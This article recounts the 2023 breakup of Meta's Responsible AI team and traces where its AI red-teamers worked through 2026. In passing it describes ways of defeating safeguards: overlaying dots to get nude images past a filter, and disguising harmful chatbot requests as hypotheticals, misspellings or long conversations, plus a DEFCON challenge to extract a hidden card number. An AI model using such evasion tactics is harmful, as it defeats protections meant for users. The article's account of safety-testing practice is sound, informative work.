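# The breakup of Meta's Responsible AI team in November 2023 and what happened to its red-teaming

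## Meta's Responsible AI team and AI red team before November 2023

In November 2023, Meta broke up its central Responsible AI team (RAI), which worked on the fairness, transparency and robustness of the company's AI systems. Most of its members moved to the organization that builds Meta's generative AI products and others moved to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*, which cites an internal post seen by The Information. The engineer who led RAI had come from Meta's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their faults, so it is unclear what happened to that work after the breakup.

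### What the Responsible AI team did

RAI grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, news broke that the political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook, as Meta was called until October 2021. The company's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had written some of its first ad-targeting algorithms, to start a team that would examine how such algorithms affected society. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, reconstructed the team's early years from interviews with its leader and with current and former employees. The team started in April 2018 with five people, under the name Society and AI Lab (SAIL). In 2020 it merged with a data privacy team to form Responsible AI.

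This double origin is probably why accounts of RAI give different founding dates. Counting from the merger gives 2020. Facebook wrote in March 2021 that it had created RAI "several years ago", which fits only if SAIL counts as the same team. Rachad Alao, RAI's engineering director, joined in April 2019, after SAIL was founded but before the merger.

SAIL's members hoped to start by writing guidelines for the product teams, and later to become the hub that evaluated AI projects across the company and stopped those that broke the guidelines. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get funding for work that didn't help Facebook grow. In September 2018, while Donald Trump was accusing the platforms of suppressing conservatives, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero Candela for the first time since SAIL's creation and made AI bias his top priority. Bias here means that an algorithm discriminates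 against a group of users, for instance by showing a job advertisement to white people but not to minorities. Hao argues that this priority suited the company because it answered critics and regulators without changing the algorithms that ranked posts for engagement. A Facebook spokesperson disputed that motive, telling her that the company had built the team because it was the right thing to do.

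The main product of this work was Fairness Flow, a tool that let engineers compare a model's accuracy across groups of users, such as a face detector's accuracy across ages and skin tones or a speech recognizer's across accents. It came with four definitions of fairness, which can contradict one another, so engineers had to choose between them. But the testing was largely optional in early 2021. Teams working on the news feed and the ad service didn't have to run it, nobody enforced the guidance on which definition to use, and pay incentives were still tied to engagement and growth.

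RAI's guidance had little binding force, as one dispute shows. Its documentation held that a fair misinformation detector should flag more conservative posts if conservatives posted more misinformation, and likewise for liberals. Staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, took fairness to mean that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation on those grounds. Many such incidents happened before the company adopted Fairness Flow, and a spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern. Still, the policy staff had the power to hold back a model, while RAI had only a tool and some written advice.

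*Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI* (Facebook, 2021), published three months after Hao's article, gave a more hopeful picture. Product teams in the AI organization were beginning to adopt fairness goals, and the company aimed to eventually require them everywhere. Facebook had also released Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos of people of different ages, genders and skin tones, so researchers could check whether vision and audio models worked equally well for all of them. The company prepared a second version in 2022 and added two datasets for measuring bias in language models.

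RAI's other public output was documentation. A system card explains to outsiders how a whole ranking system works, while the older "model card" describes a single model. Meta (2022) published the first system card that February, for the ranking of the Instagram feed. Meta's *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) extended the format to recommendation systems across Facebook and Instagram that June. System cards explain why a user sees a post, but they don't cover whether someone can trick the system, which was the red team's responsibility.

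### Red-teaming and the AI red team

Red-teaming a system means attacking it as an adversary or a careless user might, to find its failures before others do. An AI red team does this to an AI model. The term comes from military exercises, and computer security specialists borrowed it for people who break into their own employer's network.

In 2019, users could get nude photographs past Facebook's nudity filter by laying dots or a grid over the skin, according to The Hustle's *Facebook's plan to crack down on porn*. When Facebook caught on, users switched to other shapes. A human moderator would have recognized the nudity at once, but the filter had learned from example images and the dots changed the patterns it relied on, so there was no faulty line of code to repair. A red-teamer facing such a filter tries many overlays, works out what kind of change defeats it, and gives the results to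 engineers who can retrain the model against that whole type of change. The Hustle wrote in 2020 that Facebook's AI Red Team tested for patterns of failure, whereas ordinary security testers look for a bug.

Most of the team's work at that stage was of this kind. In 2021 Facebook said the AI Red Team worked with product teams to test how well its "integrity systems" stood up to hostile users. The company uses "integrity" to cover problems such as misinformation, hate speech and manipulated media. Facebook set up the Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and academic researchers. More than 2,000 participants used data created by Facebook to train models to recognize faked videos. In May 2021 Facebook held an "AI Red Table", an online event where companies compared their methods for testing robustness.

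The 2021 post describes all of this under "Robustness & Safety", one of the five pillars of Responsible AI, but the red team was probably not part of RAI. The post covers work from RAI and from elsewhere in the company, and it credits RAI by name with the fairness tools but not with the red team. Meta's *Joanna Bitton*, a staff biography, places her in "the AI Red Team at Facebook AI Applied Research". That appears to be the applied group Quiñonero Candela ran before he founded SAIL; Hao calls that group FAIAR. The biography still uses the company's old name, so it most likely describes the arrangement before October 2021. At that time, then, "responsible AI" was a company-wide heading that covered both the RAI team and the red team.

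Generative AI changed what a red team had to look for. In testing a moderation filter, a red team looks for harmful content that the filter fails to catch, and there is usually a right answer for any given photograph. A chatbot can write the harmful content itself, in reply to any of an unlimited number of requests. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes technology companies forming internal governance and safety teams for generative AI as the public began to probe the new models, including Meta's Llama. Meta already had people who knew how to attack a model. By August 2023 some of them were working on generative systems, including Bitton and Cristian Canton Ferrer, who co-wrote the paper on Code Llama, a version of Llama that writes computer code.

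### Cristian Canton and the link between the teams

Canton is the clearest link between RAI and red-teaming. He trained in computer vision, earned a doctorate at the Technical University of Catalonia and worked at Microsoft before joining Facebook, where he managed teams that detected objectionable and harmful content. RSA Conference's *Cristian Canton*, a speaker biography, adds that he "supported" the AI Red Team, which dealt with weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI in misinformation and election interference. At Meta, "supported" seems to mean "managed", since TWYN's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a biography for a keynote lecture, uses the same verb for what he did as head of RAI.

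He became RAI's head of engineering in November 2021, according to *Cristian Canton*, an entry on The Org, a site that collects company organization charts. This gave RAI a head of engineering with a background in adversarial testing, but it does not prove that the red team moved with him. The biographies list the red team as an earlier post.

Esteban Arcaute signed a company post as "Director, Responsible AI" in January 2023. Canton's RSA Conference biography lists the same title for him, along with that of engineering head. By September 2023 Canton called himself "Head of Responsible AI". He may have succeeded Arcaute during the year, or the two may have divided the work for a time.

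Canton, as head of RAI, gave a lecture in September 2023 on Llama 2, the large language model Meta had released in July. One of the three parts of his slides, *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, was about red-teaming. He argued that a language model can do so many things, and has learned from such varied data, that waiting to see what goes wrong in use is not enough. He added that benchmarks, which put a fixed list of questions to a model, "do not tell the whole story" either. Red-teaming lets testers explore what he called the long tails, the rare requests that no fixed list contains. The slides then cover a taxonomy of risks, a protocol for evaluation, and ways of measuring whether the attacks led to a better model.

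Two months before the breakup, the head of RAI explained in a public lecture how Meta red-teamed its main generative model. The lecture is good evidence that RAI's leadership was involved in that work, or at least spoke for it. It is weaker evidence about which department the testers worked in, since a head of responsible AI might well present other departments' work. According to the TWYN biography, Canton had "recently" widened his scope to all aspects of responsible AI for generative AI, but the biography is undated, so the change could have come before the breakup or because of it.

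### From central team to compliance

While red-teaming was becoming more important, RAI was losing standing in the company. In June 2022 Meta (2022) announced that it would dissolve its central AI organization and return ownership of AI systems to the product groups. It said the central organization had found it hard to integrate its work deeply enough into products. RAI joined the Social Impact team, which built tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platform, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Jerome Pesenti, the vice president who had run the AI organization and drawn up the plan, was to leave the same month.

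Schroepfer had once argued the opposite, telling Hao that an important and ill-defined problem needs a dedicated team, and that even after product teams take on more of the work, "the central team is still needed" to keep up with the state of the art. By 2022 Andrew Bosworth had replaced him as chief technology officer. A central team can stay independent of the people whose product it examines, but those people can easily ignore it, as Fairness Flow had already shown.

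The June 2022 announcement leaves out the AI red team. Meta moved the applied AI teams that protected users of its platforms into product engineering. The red team tested moderation filters, so it might well have moved with them, but that is a guess.

Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). The team's name is easy to confuse with RAI's, and retellings often conflate the two closures. Responsible Innovation examined all kinds of products, with or without AI, for potential harm to users and society. It had more than 20 members, including ethicists, and had advised Facebook Dating against a race filter, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking are we the baddies*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Facebook's *Responsible innovation* lists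 the ten dimensions of the team's reviews, which include safety, privacy, voice and environmental sustainability. The team ran workshops and office hours for product staff but, unlike RAI, did not build tools for measuring models. Its closure removed one place where someone could question a product early in its design, but RAI lasted another fourteen months.

In October 2023 Business Insider reported that RAI had started in 2020 with 30 people, grown to nearly 40, and then shrunk to an estimated 25, a loss of more than a third but less than the half that some accounts describe. These figures come from a summary on Benzinga, *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*, which was produced partly with AI tools, so they deserve some caution. Benzinga says the staff cuts followed the merger with Social Impact and came amid mass layoffs that Zuckerberg justified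 as a drive for efficiency. It also mentions "competing interests and competing for resources", and insiders who thought the system cards had taken too long.

According to the same report, the work shifted towards legal compliance. One employee described the new task as making sure "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti dated the shift to 2022, under Arcaute, and called it reasonable, but acknowledged that not everyone at the company welcomed it.

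Meta's own publications make the turn toward compliance believable. The US housing department had accused Facebook of showing housing advertisements according to race and other protected traits. *Meta's progress and learnings in AI fairness and transparency* (Meta, 2023) prominently features the Variance Reduction System, which the company designed as part of a settlement with the Justice Department. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery when the two groups differ too much. It was serious engineering and, unlike Fairness Flow, was backed by a legal obligation. Compliance may therefore have strengthened part of RAI's fairness work while narrowing the team's purpose. It offered less to red-teaming, since the housing settlement did not require Meta to test chatbots by attacking them.

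Benzinga's account of Business Insider's figures doesn't break them down by job. The 25 people remaining in October 2023 may have included the testers who red-teamed Llama 2. Alternatively, those testers may already have worked in the generative AI organization, in which case colleagues joined them there after the breakup a month later.

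## What press reports, Meta and outside commentators said about the breakup

The Information, a subscription technology news site, first reported the breakup on Saturday, 18 November 2023. Its reporters had seen an internal post about the reorganization, and Jon Carvill, a Meta spokesman, gave them a comment. Nearly everything other outlets published about the breakup that month came from that post or from a short statement by Meta.

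### From The Information to Meta's confirmation

Reuters reported the story the same day. In its first version, Gursimran Kaur wrote that Meta was "breaking up" the team as it put more resources into generative AI, and attributed all of this to The Information because Meta had not yet answered Reuters. Meta replied by email that afternoon, and Reuters rewrote the story. The new version, *Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023), kept "breaks up" in the headline, but its text described Meta as "dispersing" the members among other groups, where they would keep working to prevent harms from AI. At least one site published Reuters' new text under a milder headline, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*.

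The two versions agree on where most people went and differ mainly on why. The rewrite replaced Kaur's line about diverting resources, which came from The Information, with Meta's explanation that it wanted to bring the staff closer to the development of core products and technologies. Reuters also attributed the promise of continued work on preventing harm to Meta. The rewrite is the most useful of the follow-ups because Meta confirmed the moves to Reuters directly. Until then, the evidence was one outlet's account of a post that no other outlet had seen.

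The Verge published the first version of *Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team* (2023) before it had a reply from Meta, and took the news entirely from The Information. It added background from Business Insider's October report on how RAI had already shrunk. Business Insider had called what remained after the layoffs "a shell of a team" and said it had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with stakeholders before it could implement an initiative.

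*Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus on generative AI*, a story by the Indian news agency IANS, includes two more details from The Information. The AI infrastructure unit, where some of the members were going, works on the systems and tools for building and running AI products. The changes were also "part of a wider reshuffle of the AI teams", so Meta may not have singled out RAI. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), published two days after the first report, only repeats The Information and Reuters.

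Meta confirmed that it had disbanded RAI as a team and moved most of its members to the Generative AI organization (GenAI) and some to AI infrastructure. None of these reports says how many people went to each. If Business Insider's October estimate of 25 members was right, at least 13 went to GenAI. The reports also don't name anyone who moved, their new managers, or whoever would take over Fairness Flow and the system cards.

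The press reports don't mention red-teaming. This may be because Meta's red-teamers worked outside RAI, or because the reporters had only one internal post and one email to work from on a Saturday, so the omission is weak evidence either way. The Verge described RAI's job as finding problems in how Meta trained its AI, such as data that wasn't diverse enough, so its readers had no reason to connect the team with red-teaming.

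### Meta's reasons

Meta gave two reasons for the change and one assurance about what would follow. All three are vague, but each implies something about what should have happened next.

The first reason was to move staff closer to core products. Meta (2022) had used the same argument when it dissolved its central AI organization, writing that centralized approaches reach their limits "when the last mile proves to be too far for downstream teams". But that reorganization had left RAI in Social Impact, organizationally far from the systems it was supposed to examine. On this reading, Meta was only moving RAI closer to products in November 2023, as it had done with its other AI teams seventeen months earlier.

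If that was the purpose, former RAI members should later turn up working on GenAI's products. They might have co-written model papers or tested a model before its launch, ideally with signs that their findings changed it. Nobody could check this in November 2023.

GenAI did need people. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), held on 25 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that AI would be the company's biggest investment area in 2024. He wanted to avoid adding many new positions, so Meta would cut back projects outside AI and shift their staff to AI work. The company had just begun to roll out its assistant, Meta AI, and he expected "dialing in these products" to be the theme for much of the next year. Moving two dozen people with AI experience into GenAI fits this plan well, but it would fit equally well whether they went there to make the products safer or to build features,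 so outsiders can't tell from the plan which it was.

The second reason was that the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs". A charitable reading is that a small central team can examine only a few systems itself, while people inside a large product organization can get its engineers to do much of the checking. If so, more people would be doing safety work, or more systems would be tested, than before the change, but Meta published no before or after counts of either. On the October call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said new positions in 2024 would go to AI, infrastructure, Reality Labs (the virtual-reality division), monetization, and "our regulatory and compliance needs". Responsible AI work could come under AI, under regulatory and compliance needs, or under none of these categories.

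Meta said the former members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use". If they did, RAI's work outside generative AI would go on, including fairness tests on the systems that rank posts and choose advertisements. There was still plenty of that work to do, as Zuckerberg told investors on the same call that improved recommendations had raised the time people spent on Facebook by 7% that year and on Instagram by 6%. But a manager in GenAI had little reason to lend staff to check the ad system, and could decide that such a check was not "relevant". This assurance is the easiest to check later because Meta's output before the breakup was public, including its system cards, two of which it had recently added for its generative tools.

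There is also reason to discount such assurances. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies, and *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected the answers on 27 October. Meta (2023) wrote that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Three weeks later Meta had disbanded the team, and it now said that it would "continue to prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development". This new commitment was to an activity rather than a team, which makes it much harder for an outsider to verify. The policy staff who wrote the summit document may not have known about the plan to break up the team. In March, Meta representatives had also told Fortune (2023) that ethics was still a cornerstone of the company's AI research, for an article reporting that AI ethics teams had been among the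 first cut as technology companies reduced costs.

The summit document has more information about red-teaming than the November reports. Meta wrote that "various groups of internal employees, contract workers, and external vendors" had attacked Llama 2 before its release. They tried requests about criminal planning, human trafficking and unqualified medical advice, among other subjects, and disguised them as hypothetical questions, misspelled them or spread them over a long conversation. Separate tests checked whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Meta called those findings marginal and said it had mitigated them.

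Nothing in this account credits RAI, which appears elsewhere in the document in connection with privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. This could mean that red-teaming was a separate operation and that the breakup did not affect it. But the British government had set the headings, including "model evaluations and red teaming", so the document would have treated the subject separately in any case. The "groups of internal employees" could also have included members of RAI.

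### Outside explanations

Meta didn't respond when the trade publication TechTarget asked for comment, so TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* relies on four outside observers, who were interpreting the same few facts as everyone else.

Michael Bennett, responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, offered three explanations and noted that more than one could be true. One was that RAI needed to contribute more to revenue. Saving on salaries is an unlikely motive, since the team had two dozen people and Meta made $11.6 billion in profit on $34.1 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2023. Bennett's explanation is more plausible if Meta was short of skilled people rather than money. Meta was trying to staff its generative products without much hiring, and RAI's engineers already knew the company's AI systems.

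Bennett also suggested that the breakup might be a strategic redistribution, in which the team's members would keep doing responsible AI work from new positions. This restates Meta's own account and has the same problem.

Bennett's third suggestion was that Meta was turning to legal compliance. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety in October, and European governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act. Bennett thought Meta might expect legal compliance to matter more within six to twelve months than advice from an in-house ethics team. Li's plan to add compliance staff gives this some support, but where Meta reassigned the team counts against it. RAI had already turned towards compliance by October, according to Business Insider's sources, so Meta had a reason to keep the team together if it was preparing for regulation. Instead, it moved the team's members to product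 and infrastructure engineering.

Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, connected the breakup with the "year of efficiency", Zuckerberg's name for the cuts of 2023. "It's streamlining and refocusing on core products," he told TechTarget. Cost-cutting fits poorly with the timing, because Meta had "substantially completed" its planned layoffs by late October, with a workforce 24% smaller than a year before, according to TheWrap's *Meta Reports 23% Increase in Q3 Revenue to $34.1 Billion* (2023). Moving staff between departments also doesn't save their salaries. Lai's point about core products is close to what Meta told Reuters and what Zuckerberg had told investors.

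Alan Pelz-Sharpe of the analyst firm Deep Analysis took the most pessimistic view, telling TechTarget that the pursuit of profit will "always win out" unless someone polices AI firmly. He did not think companies wanted to release harmful AI, but he thought they saw no business sense in spending the time and money needed to make it truly safe. RAI's history gives his view some support, because the fairness system with real force behind it, the one for housing advertisements, came out of a legal settlement.

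Meta's reading of its voluntary safety commitments also helps his case, because it excluded the chatbots that the public was starting to use. Meta and other AI companies had made the commitments to the White House in July 2023. When Senator Edward Markey asked how Meta would honor them in its new chatbots, Meta (2023) replied on 25 October that they were for the industry's frontier models, "as distinct from our recently released AI features developed using Llama 2". It then described the steps it was taking anyway.

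"Always" is too strong, however. Meta red-teamed Llama 2 even though no law required it to. A company that wants people to use its chatbot has a commercial reason to stop it from giving out bomb recipes or insulting users, since any user can post a screenshot. That incentive is much weaker when the harm shows up only in statistics, as when a system serves one group of users slightly worse than another. If Pelz-Sharpe is right about incentives, the breakup threatened RAI's fairness work more than it threatened red-teaming.

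### Embedding safety staff in product teams, or keeping them independent

Kashyap Kompella, who heads the analyst firm RPA2AI Research, gave TechTarget the most favorable assessment. He saw "definitely some logic" in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each side could gain from understanding the other's goals, methods and constraints. But he advises his clients to use a hybrid, in which ethics staff work with product teams during development and a separate governance layer oversees risk, legal matters and compliance.

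Microsoft had reorganized more harshly in March 2023, when it laid off its entire ethics and society team (Schiffer and Newton, 2023, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, whereas the November reports mention no such body remaining at Meta.

The argument for embedding is that advice from outside a product team is easy to ignore or misunderstand. A former employee of the Microsoft team, whose remarks Gizmodo reproduced, said colleagues would read the central office's principles and respond, "I don't know how this applies," and the team's job was to show them. Microsoft defended the layoffs by saying that its product teams now had their own staff accountable for applying the company's AI principles, according to Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023).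 Meta had run into the same problem with Fairness Flow, which its product teams could decline to use.

The practical case for working inside the organization that builds a model is even stronger for red-teamers. It makes it easier for them to get the access they need before release, to learn what has changed since the last version, and to have an engineer retrain the model or add a filter, without which their findings are of little use.

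The argument for independence is that an embedded tester who finds a model isn't ready has to report this to a manager whose job is to launch the product, and the finding delays the product group. A tester who has worked on a model for months may also share its builders' blind spots. Friedler, Singh and colleagues warn about this second danger in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief that the research institute Data & Society published in October 2023. They write that a company that tests behind closed doors has to take extra care to include people "far enough from the creation of the system" to find failures nobody expected.

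Shortly before the British summit, Microsoft said publicly that its AI Red Team was "independent of our product-building teams". Meta's summit document describes its own red-teamers' methods in some detail but contains no such statement about them. This omission doesn't prove they lacked independence. Meta had also used outside vendors and submitted its model to a public red-teaming event.

In *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, an article for the AI news site Maginative, Chris McKay acknowledged that absorbing the team might bring responsible AI practices into product development more directly, but he doubted that this could replace a dedicated team's oversight. His doubt is reasonable, but he assumed that RAI had been exercising oversight. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy, and Hao's reporting shows that the policy staff had the power to hold back a model. Meta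 therefore lost less oversight than McKay implied. Still, even a team without a veto can take a problem to someone other than the product's manager. The November reports don't give the embedded staff's reporting lines, so it is unclear whether they could still do this.

### What red-teaming could not take over from RAI

Friedler and colleagues argue that red-teaming works well for finding specific faults in a technical system but can't effectively assess or reduce the harms that arise once people use the system in social settings. They wrote before the breakup and weren't discussing Meta's organization. But if they are right, much of what RAI did could have disappeared even if every red-teamer at Meta had kept working after November 2023 with the same access and authority.

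A red-teaming exercise needs a definition of success clear enough that everyone agrees when a tester has found a flaw, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number or getting past a filter for offensive content. Testing for fairness this way requires a precise and widely accepted definition of it, because people will look at the same output and disagree about whether it is fair. RAI had faced this problem with the competing definitions in Fairness Flow.

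Friedler and colleagues based part of their argument on the public event to which Meta had submitted its model, held at the DEFCON security conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. More than 2,200 people attacked language models from eight developers in 50-minute sessions, trying to complete 21 challenges. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden card number. It drew over 2,000 submissions, more than a thousand of them successful. Across the event, judges accepted about half of all submissions. The organizers had fixed the challenges in advance, so participants could not discover kinds of failure that were not on the list. Some participants thought this disqualified the exercise as red-teaming.

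One challenge did concern bias. Participants had to get a model to assert that people of a certain group are less "valuable" than others, and a single transcript is enough to show that they succeeded. A single transcript can't show whether an assistant gives worse medical information to people who write in a particular dialect, a problem that may not involve an attacker at all. To find out, someone has to ask the assistant many ordinary questions with and without the dialect, decide what "worse" means, and compare the averages. This is much closer to RAI's work on speech recognizers and face detectors than to a red-teamer's work on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse.

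One could object that this defines red-teaming too narrowly, since a company could hire testers from many backgrounds, let them explore freely and count biased answers as failures. Friedler and colleagues accept that a broad, participatory exercise can find unexpected faults, but they want impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation alongside it. A wider definition also risks making the method vague. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of how companies and researchers use red-teaming, found that the purpose of the exercises was often unclear. The review considered red-teaming valuable, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk verges on "security theater". More recently, *Red teaming LLMs as socio-technical practice* found that practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook differences between users and the context in which people use a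 model.

Meta's letter to Markey contains an example of the substitution these researchers warn about. Markey had asked whether Meta had tested its chatbots for discrimination by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and if so, which tests it had run. Kevin Martin, Meta's vice president for North American policy, cited red-teaming, further training of the models and filters that catch harmful responses. He added that Meta was "taking steps to help reduce potential bias" and that feedback from users would help. He named no test that compared how the chatbots treated different groups, and he did not mention the Responsible AI team, which Meta broke up a little over three weeks later.

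## Where the red-teamers worked afterwards, and whom they reported to

Neither Meta's statement in November 2023 nor the press coverage mentioned the red-teamers, so the evidence about them comes from speaker biographies, a job advertisement and the author lists of papers. A speaker biography gives someone's unit around the time of the talk. An author list shows that people worked on the same project, but not which department employed them. These sources rarely show when or why a person moved, and they can't show how much authority a tester had when a model did badly.

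### The Llama 3 red team in August 2024

On 9 August 2024, four Meta employees gave a talk at the DEFCON security conference on how they had red-teamed Llama 3. *Taming the Beast* (Pavlova and Evtimov, 2024), the program entry for the talk, described the speakers as "the core AI Red Team at Meta". Three of them, Maya Pavlova, Ivan Evtimov and Joanna Bitton, listed their unit as GenAI Trust & Safety. This is good evidence that, nine months after the breakup, most of the core red team worked inside the organization that built the model they were testing, since people seldom misstate their own department.

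It is harder to tell how they got there. Bitton, an original member of Facebook's AI red team, wrote AugLy, a software library that alters images, audio, video and text so that they evade classifiers, much as users had once put dots over nude photographs. Her DEFCON biography credits her with more than five years of work on "critical Responsible AI issues", which probably refers to the subject rather than the RAI team. Five years takes her back to 2019, and Canton created the AI red team only in 2020, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025). Facebook also used the term for the subject when it listed red-teaming under Responsible AI in 2021.

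Pavlova is the clearest case of someone who moved from RAI's work to red-teaming. She had worked on scaling "Responsible AI's fairness evaluation platforms" and had "now pivoted" to automating attacks on models. Her move fits Meta's stated aim of bringing RAI's staff closer to products, but she is one of about two dozen people, and she may have moved before the breakup, since RAI was already losing staff before October 2023. She also knew the red-teamers long before the breakup, as Meta's page on Bitton lists a July 2022 paper, *Adversarial Text Normalization*, that she wrote with Bitton and Evtimov.

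Evtimov had studied adversarial machine learning at the University of Washington. He was the technical lead for red-teaming Code Llama, which Meta released in August 2023, and later for Llama 3. He was therefore leading attacks on a generative model at least three months before Meta broke up RAI.

The fourth speaker, Aaron Grattafiori, came from the security red team. He had led it for more than six years, simulating ransomware attacks, insider threats and compromises of the company's suppliers. The program entry lists him as a lead for AI red-teaming but gives no unit, so he may have worked outside GenAI. The talk was to cover which lessons from decades of security work apply to AI models and which don't.

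The Code Llama paper lists Evtimov and Grattafiori as co-authors, along with Bitton and Canton. Three of the four DEFCON speakers were therefore already working on a generative model alongside RAI's leadership in the summer of 2023. This counts against a simple account in which the breakup moved red-teamers from RAI to GenAI. They may have been in GenAI all along, or they may have changed departments in November and kept doing the same work. No source found dates a transfer by any of them to November 2023.

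The most likely account is that red-teaming continued inside the product organization, with people from the original AI red team, RAI's fairness work and network security. This is an inference from four short biographies and two author lists. Pavlova may have joined because of the breakup, but whether it contributed anything else is unknown.

GenAI also advertised generative AI red-teaming posts in London or Paris. The advertisement, *AI Research Scientist*, called red-teaming and stress-testing the Llama models "a critical part" of developing them responsibly. It is undated but most likely dates from 2024 or early 2025, because it refers to "multimodal" Llama models, which handle images as well as text, and names the GenAI organization, which Meta split up in May 2025. Llama 2 handled only text. The advertisement doesn't prove that Meta filled the posts, but Meta probably wouldn't have advertised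 them if it had been winding down its red-teaming.

The duties listed in the advertisement don't include reporting a model's faults to whoever decides on its release. Candidates needed a doctorate and a record of influential publications, and the job was to lead research, publish it and contribute results that Meta could use in products. Apart from the title and one sentence of introduction, the advertisement could be for almost any AI research post. Job advertisements are often boilerplate, so the omission is only slight evidence that the red-teamers had no such duty.

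### Canton's title after the breakup

Cristian Canton's later career complicates this account because he kept the title of head of Responsible AI after Meta disbanded the team. A 2024 festival page at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona described him as "Head of the Responsible AI organization at Meta". ELLIS Unimore's *Seminar from Cristian Canton Ferrer* (2025), the notice for a lecture he gave in Modena on 28 January 2025, used the same description fourteen months after the breakup. The two biographies are identical, so Canton or his office probably supplied both, and the second adds little evidence to the first.

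RAI's function may have survived inside GenAI, with Canton running it under the old name. The Modena lecture was to include a walk-through of Llama 3 and the efforts to make it more responsible. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, after the breakup, so Canton was still close enough to the safety work on Meta's main model to present it. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center also credits him with a key role in guarding "successive versions" of Llama against misuse, bias and security threats.

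Alternatively, Canton may have kept the title without the team. Meta had promised that former RAI members would keep supporting responsible AI efforts across the company, and someone could have coordinated those efforts with few or no staff. At DEFCON in August 2024, Pavlova mentioned Responsible AI only as something she used to work on, and she and her two colleagues gave GenAI Trust & Safety as their unit. If a Responsible AI organization still existed then, it could have been the parent of GenAI Trust & Safety, but no source found connects the two.

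Both accounts could be partly right. Canton may have overseen safety work on Llama while no longer leading a separate team for fairness and transparency. His continued involvement with Llama is well supported. The only evidence that an organization called Responsible AI existed after November 2023 is his own title in a biography, and such biographies are often out of date.

The Barcelona announcement doesn't settle the matter. It dates Canton's leadership of Responsible AI from 2021, which doesn't account for Arcaute's time as director. It also doesn't mention the breakup, but that omission means little, because a research center announcing a senior appointment has little reason to describe every reorganization of its new director's former department.

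Canton's move to the center, as associate director, became public on 2 June 2025. By then Meta was reorganizing its AI work again.

### The reorganizations of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told staff that the company would split its generative AI work between two units. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported from his memo that Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team, responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would lead AGI Foundations, whose work included the Llama models. FAIR, the company's fundamental research lab, stayed separate. Meta cut no jobs in the change, and no executives left because of it.

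Axios' account doesn't mention red-teaming or GenAI Trust & Safety. The split must have raised a problem for the testers, because a model and the assistant built on it now belonged to different managers. A red team that stayed with Llama could test the model early and ask its engineers to retrain it, but would be further from the assistant that most people used. Cox wanted each organization to have more "ownership" and to depend less on the others. Sharing safety testers would work against that aim, while giving each unit its own testers would not.

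The arrangement lasted barely a month. On 30 June, Mark Zuckerberg put the foundations, product and FAIR teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), together with a new lab for the next generation of models. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that he made Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, co-led MSL with Wang and took charge of AI products and applied research. Any red-teamers who had stayed in either half of the old GenAI organization now worked under Wang.

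That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI research, product and infrastructure units but spared TBD Lab, a smaller and newer division of MSL, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). RAI's members had moved to generative AI products and infrastructure in 2023, so those still there worked in areas Meta was cutting. How many of them lost their jobs, and whether any were red-teamers, is not public.

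### The 2026 team and its reporting line

By 2026 red-teaming was part of a team's name again. The "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and the AI Security Team wrote Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 3 June, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), dated 9 July. Muse Spark is the first of the models that MSL built after Llama. "Preparedness" means judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and "alignment" means getting it to behave as its developers intend.

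The original Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report, from that spring, lists Evtimov as an author. He therefore links the people who red-teamed Code Llama before the breakup with those who assessed Meta's models in 2026. His authorship does not show that the rest of the 2024 red team stayed, or that he belonged to the new team rather than contributing from elsewhere.

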